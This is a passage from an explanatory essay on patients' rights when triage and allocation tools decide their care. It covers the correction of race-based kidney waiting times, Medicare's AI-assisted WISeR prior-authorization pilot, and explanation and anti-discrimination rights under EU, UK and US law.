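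Suppose two patients have the same blood results, age and sex, but only one is Black. If the equation gives the patient who isn't Black an estimate of 18, it would give the Black patient 18 × 1.21 = 21.8. Only the patient who isn't Black would start to gain waiting time.

According to Obayemi and colleagues, some experts saw removing race from the equation as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to reduce race to a yes-or-no entry. In 2021, a joint task force of kidney organisations recommended removing race, and OPTN required race-neutral estimates from 27 July 2022.

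In December 2022, OPTN's board voted unanimously to restore the waiting time people had already lost, and hospitals had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to do the work. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* required each hospital to write to all its kidney candidates, whatever their race, before it reviewed the list. The hospital then had to search for Black candidates who should have qualified earlier, submit the evidence, and write to everyone again to say whether they were eligible. Hospitals that failed to comply could face a professional standards committee. All hospitals must still check newly registered patients. Because hospitals had to write to everyone, people who might wait longer because of the changes also learned why.

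The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay (2026) says included 181,314 transplant candidates. More than 21,000 Black candidates received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, compared with an average wait of three to five years. By June 2025, 7,484 of these candidates had received a kidney, though many would eventually have received one anyway. American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* describes Craig Merritt, who learned that he would be credited with four years of waiting time and had his transplant a few days later.

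The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races".

That may be slightly too reassuring, because a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. Black patients make up about 30% of the list. If all their extra transplants had come at the expense of the other 70%, the rate for the others would have fallen by only about 2.3 per 1,000 (5.3 × 30/70). A fall that small would be easy to miss, especially while total transplants were rising. The better answer to anyone who waited longer is that they had been ahead of some Black patients only because of the old equation.

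### What the kidney correction could not repair

Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained time. Some of the others may have had no earlier test to correct, because some people find out that they have kidney disease only when they urgently need dialysis. But some hospitals probably also failed to find old results. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, the network held no data on which equation had produced each patient's estimate. Every hospital therefore had to search its own records and look for test results from elsewhere.

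Obayemi and colleagues show how this worked out at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black patients were candidates for a correction.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| Hospital had no qualifying test result | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had come off the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained an average of 2.7 years (median 1.7), and one gained 21 years. Nobody knows how many of the 104 without a qualifying result had lost time. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide to requesting old test results and requiring hospitals to document their searches for those results.

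Jesse Schold, a researcher at the University of Colorado, found that hospitals varied in how many of their patients gained time. He says in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old results. The correction may therefore have done least for people who had seen a doctor least often. It also covered only people registered for a transplant, so it could not help anyone who died before joining the list.

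A hospital that uses a triage score can make corrections much easier by saving each patient's inputs, score and software version. If it later finds an error, it can redo the calculation correctly and identify everyone who lost out. When the score was used to allocate ventilators, this will often mean contacting bereaved families, but the hospital could at least tell them about the error without depending on them to find an old blood test.

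### Refusals when nothing is scarce

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people, is testing AI in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Officials chose treatments that they consider prone to fraud or waste.

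When a company refuses an injection, Medicare saves money but no other patient gets the injection, so a successful appeal takes treatment from nobody else. The scheme also excludes emergencies, so there is usually time to explain a refusal properly. An agency that can't explain refusals under these conditions will struggle to do so during an epidemic.

The official rules look fairly good. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), requires a clinician to review any request before the company refuses it on medical grounds. The company should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. It must send the doctor a letter with a "detailed explanation" and the patient a copy. The doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

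Many patients and doctors did not get what the rules promised. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to the companies in the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Doctors in Washington had complained about blank or incomplete letters. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while the Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not affected its medical reviews.

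The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing the government. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the wider set of records shows widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. But Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Even so, a patient who gets a blank letter can't tell whether the refusal was right.

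Some patients learned about the rules only when the rules affected their care. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours for his injections. On one trip, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, had three requests refused. Knowles (2026) reports in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* that he learned only at the third refusal that AI was involved, and concluded that no person had made the decision. If the company followed the rules, he was wrong, because a clinician had to review each refusal. But he had no easy way to check. The guide's list of what a letter must contain doesn't include whether the company used AI or which clinician reviewed the case.

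The right to appeal is also limited, because a patient can't formally appeal when a company refuses approval in advance. The usual appeal rights apply only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway, submits a claim, and Medicare denies it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the doctor must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Patients who can't risk the bill may therefore never be able to appeal.

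The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves. CMS does not pay them for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and it audits their decisions, so they have some reason to avoid bad refusals. But a company keeps its payment when a patient gives up, so a clear letter that helps a doctor resubmit successfully costs it money. A hospital that hires a triage supplier should make sure the supplier doesn't earn more when fewer people complain.

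Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports significant declines in use of the treatments covered by the pilot. This could mean less waste, or that patients and doctors gave up on useful treatment. The pilot's future is uncertain because the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

### What European law lets a patient demand

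In Europe, a patient's most dependable right is access to her own data. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Lucia could demand a copy of the personal data the hospital holds about her, including her test results and score. Under Article 16, she could have errors corrected. These rights apply even if a doctor made the decision without using AI. The hospital normally has a month to respond, which is reasonable for a liver waiting list but too slow to help a patient who needs a ventilator.

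Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. If such a decision uses health data, it generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Even when the decision is allowed, the patient can usually demand human intervention, present her case and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

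Most hospitals keep a clinician formally in charge, so Article 22 may not apply. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox because human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their legal claim to an explanation. This is a particular problem if the clinician nearly always follows the software's recommendation.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a triage score could count as an automated decision even if a doctor signs off on it. Evidence that triage officers almost never depart from the score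 would help a patient make this argument. But a court might treat a doctor who examines the patient differently from a bank clerk who only reads a score.

In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

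The words "actually applied" should rule out giving a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score. The suggestion about different data is less helpful in triage, because the hospital could satisfy it by telling Lucia that she needed to be under 60. The Court also ruled that if an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data, the organisation must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Lucia could seek Marek's score this way, though she might not get it.

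Ankolekar says that European law doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly answers this, but hospitals can't be sure how a judge would apply it to a decision about who gets a ventilator. The GDPR also doesn't protect the data of people who have died, so Lucia's daughter would have to rely on national law after her mother's death, when she may most want an explanation.

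The EU's AI Act offers a right that fits triage better. The Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on such a system's output, not just fully automated ones. A patient who believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she can't use Article 86 to have it reversed.

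Article 86 applies only to the uses on the Act's list, so it wouldn't necessarily cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The list includes emergency triage, which doesn't describe a liver waiting list, but it also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. Lucia's score probably falls outside the Act, because staff adding up points under a rule that people wrote are not using AI as the Act defines it.

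A patient may also have to wait for this right. The rules for listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules define which systems those are. A patient refused in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

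### British and American law

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. They generally make it easier to automate decisions but keep tighter limits on decisions that use health data. If a significant decision was made without "meaningful" human involvement, the patient can demand information about it, present her case, have a person intervene and contest the result.

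The liver list would test these rules. Surgeons can turn down a liver for the patient at the top, so people are clearly involved in that patient's case. But perhaps nobody considered the patient in tenth place, because the computer ranked nine people above her and her own doctors couldn't change the ranking. She could reasonably argue that no person was meaningfully involved in passing her over. No British court seems to have decided the point.

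British patients can also request their own data and usually receive it within a month. After a death, the Access to Health Records Act 1990 lets the patient's personal representative, or someone with a legal claim arising from the death, apply for the records in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act gives Lucia's family a way to see the facts the hospital used, but no right to a justification of the rule.

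Patients in the United States have no general federal right to an explanation of a triage decision. Under HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, they do have a right to access the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, which should include any triage score in those records. The hospital usually has 30 days to respond to a request. After a patient dies, the representative of the estate can request the records.

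American law is stronger on discrimination. A 2024 HHS rule under the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper formulas as well as AI. Hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. A hospital would have to examine the four points Lucia got for age, though the rule doesn't automatically forbid them.

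Another 2024 rule, under the Rehabilitation Act, bars hospitals from refusing treatment because of stereotypes about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It also bars them from denying treatment based on a measure that values extending a person's life less because of a disability. A woman with cerebral palsy could use this rule to challenge a score that counted her usual speech as a sign of brain failure.

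Neither rule entitles her to a letter explaining the score. She can complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, normally within 180 days. A complaint can get triage criteria changed quickly, as happened with Alabama's ventilator criteria in 2020, but it is unlikely to get her a ventilator in time. She or her family may also be able to sue, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people suing under these laws can't recover damages for emotional distress, which may be much of the harm a bereaved family has suffered.
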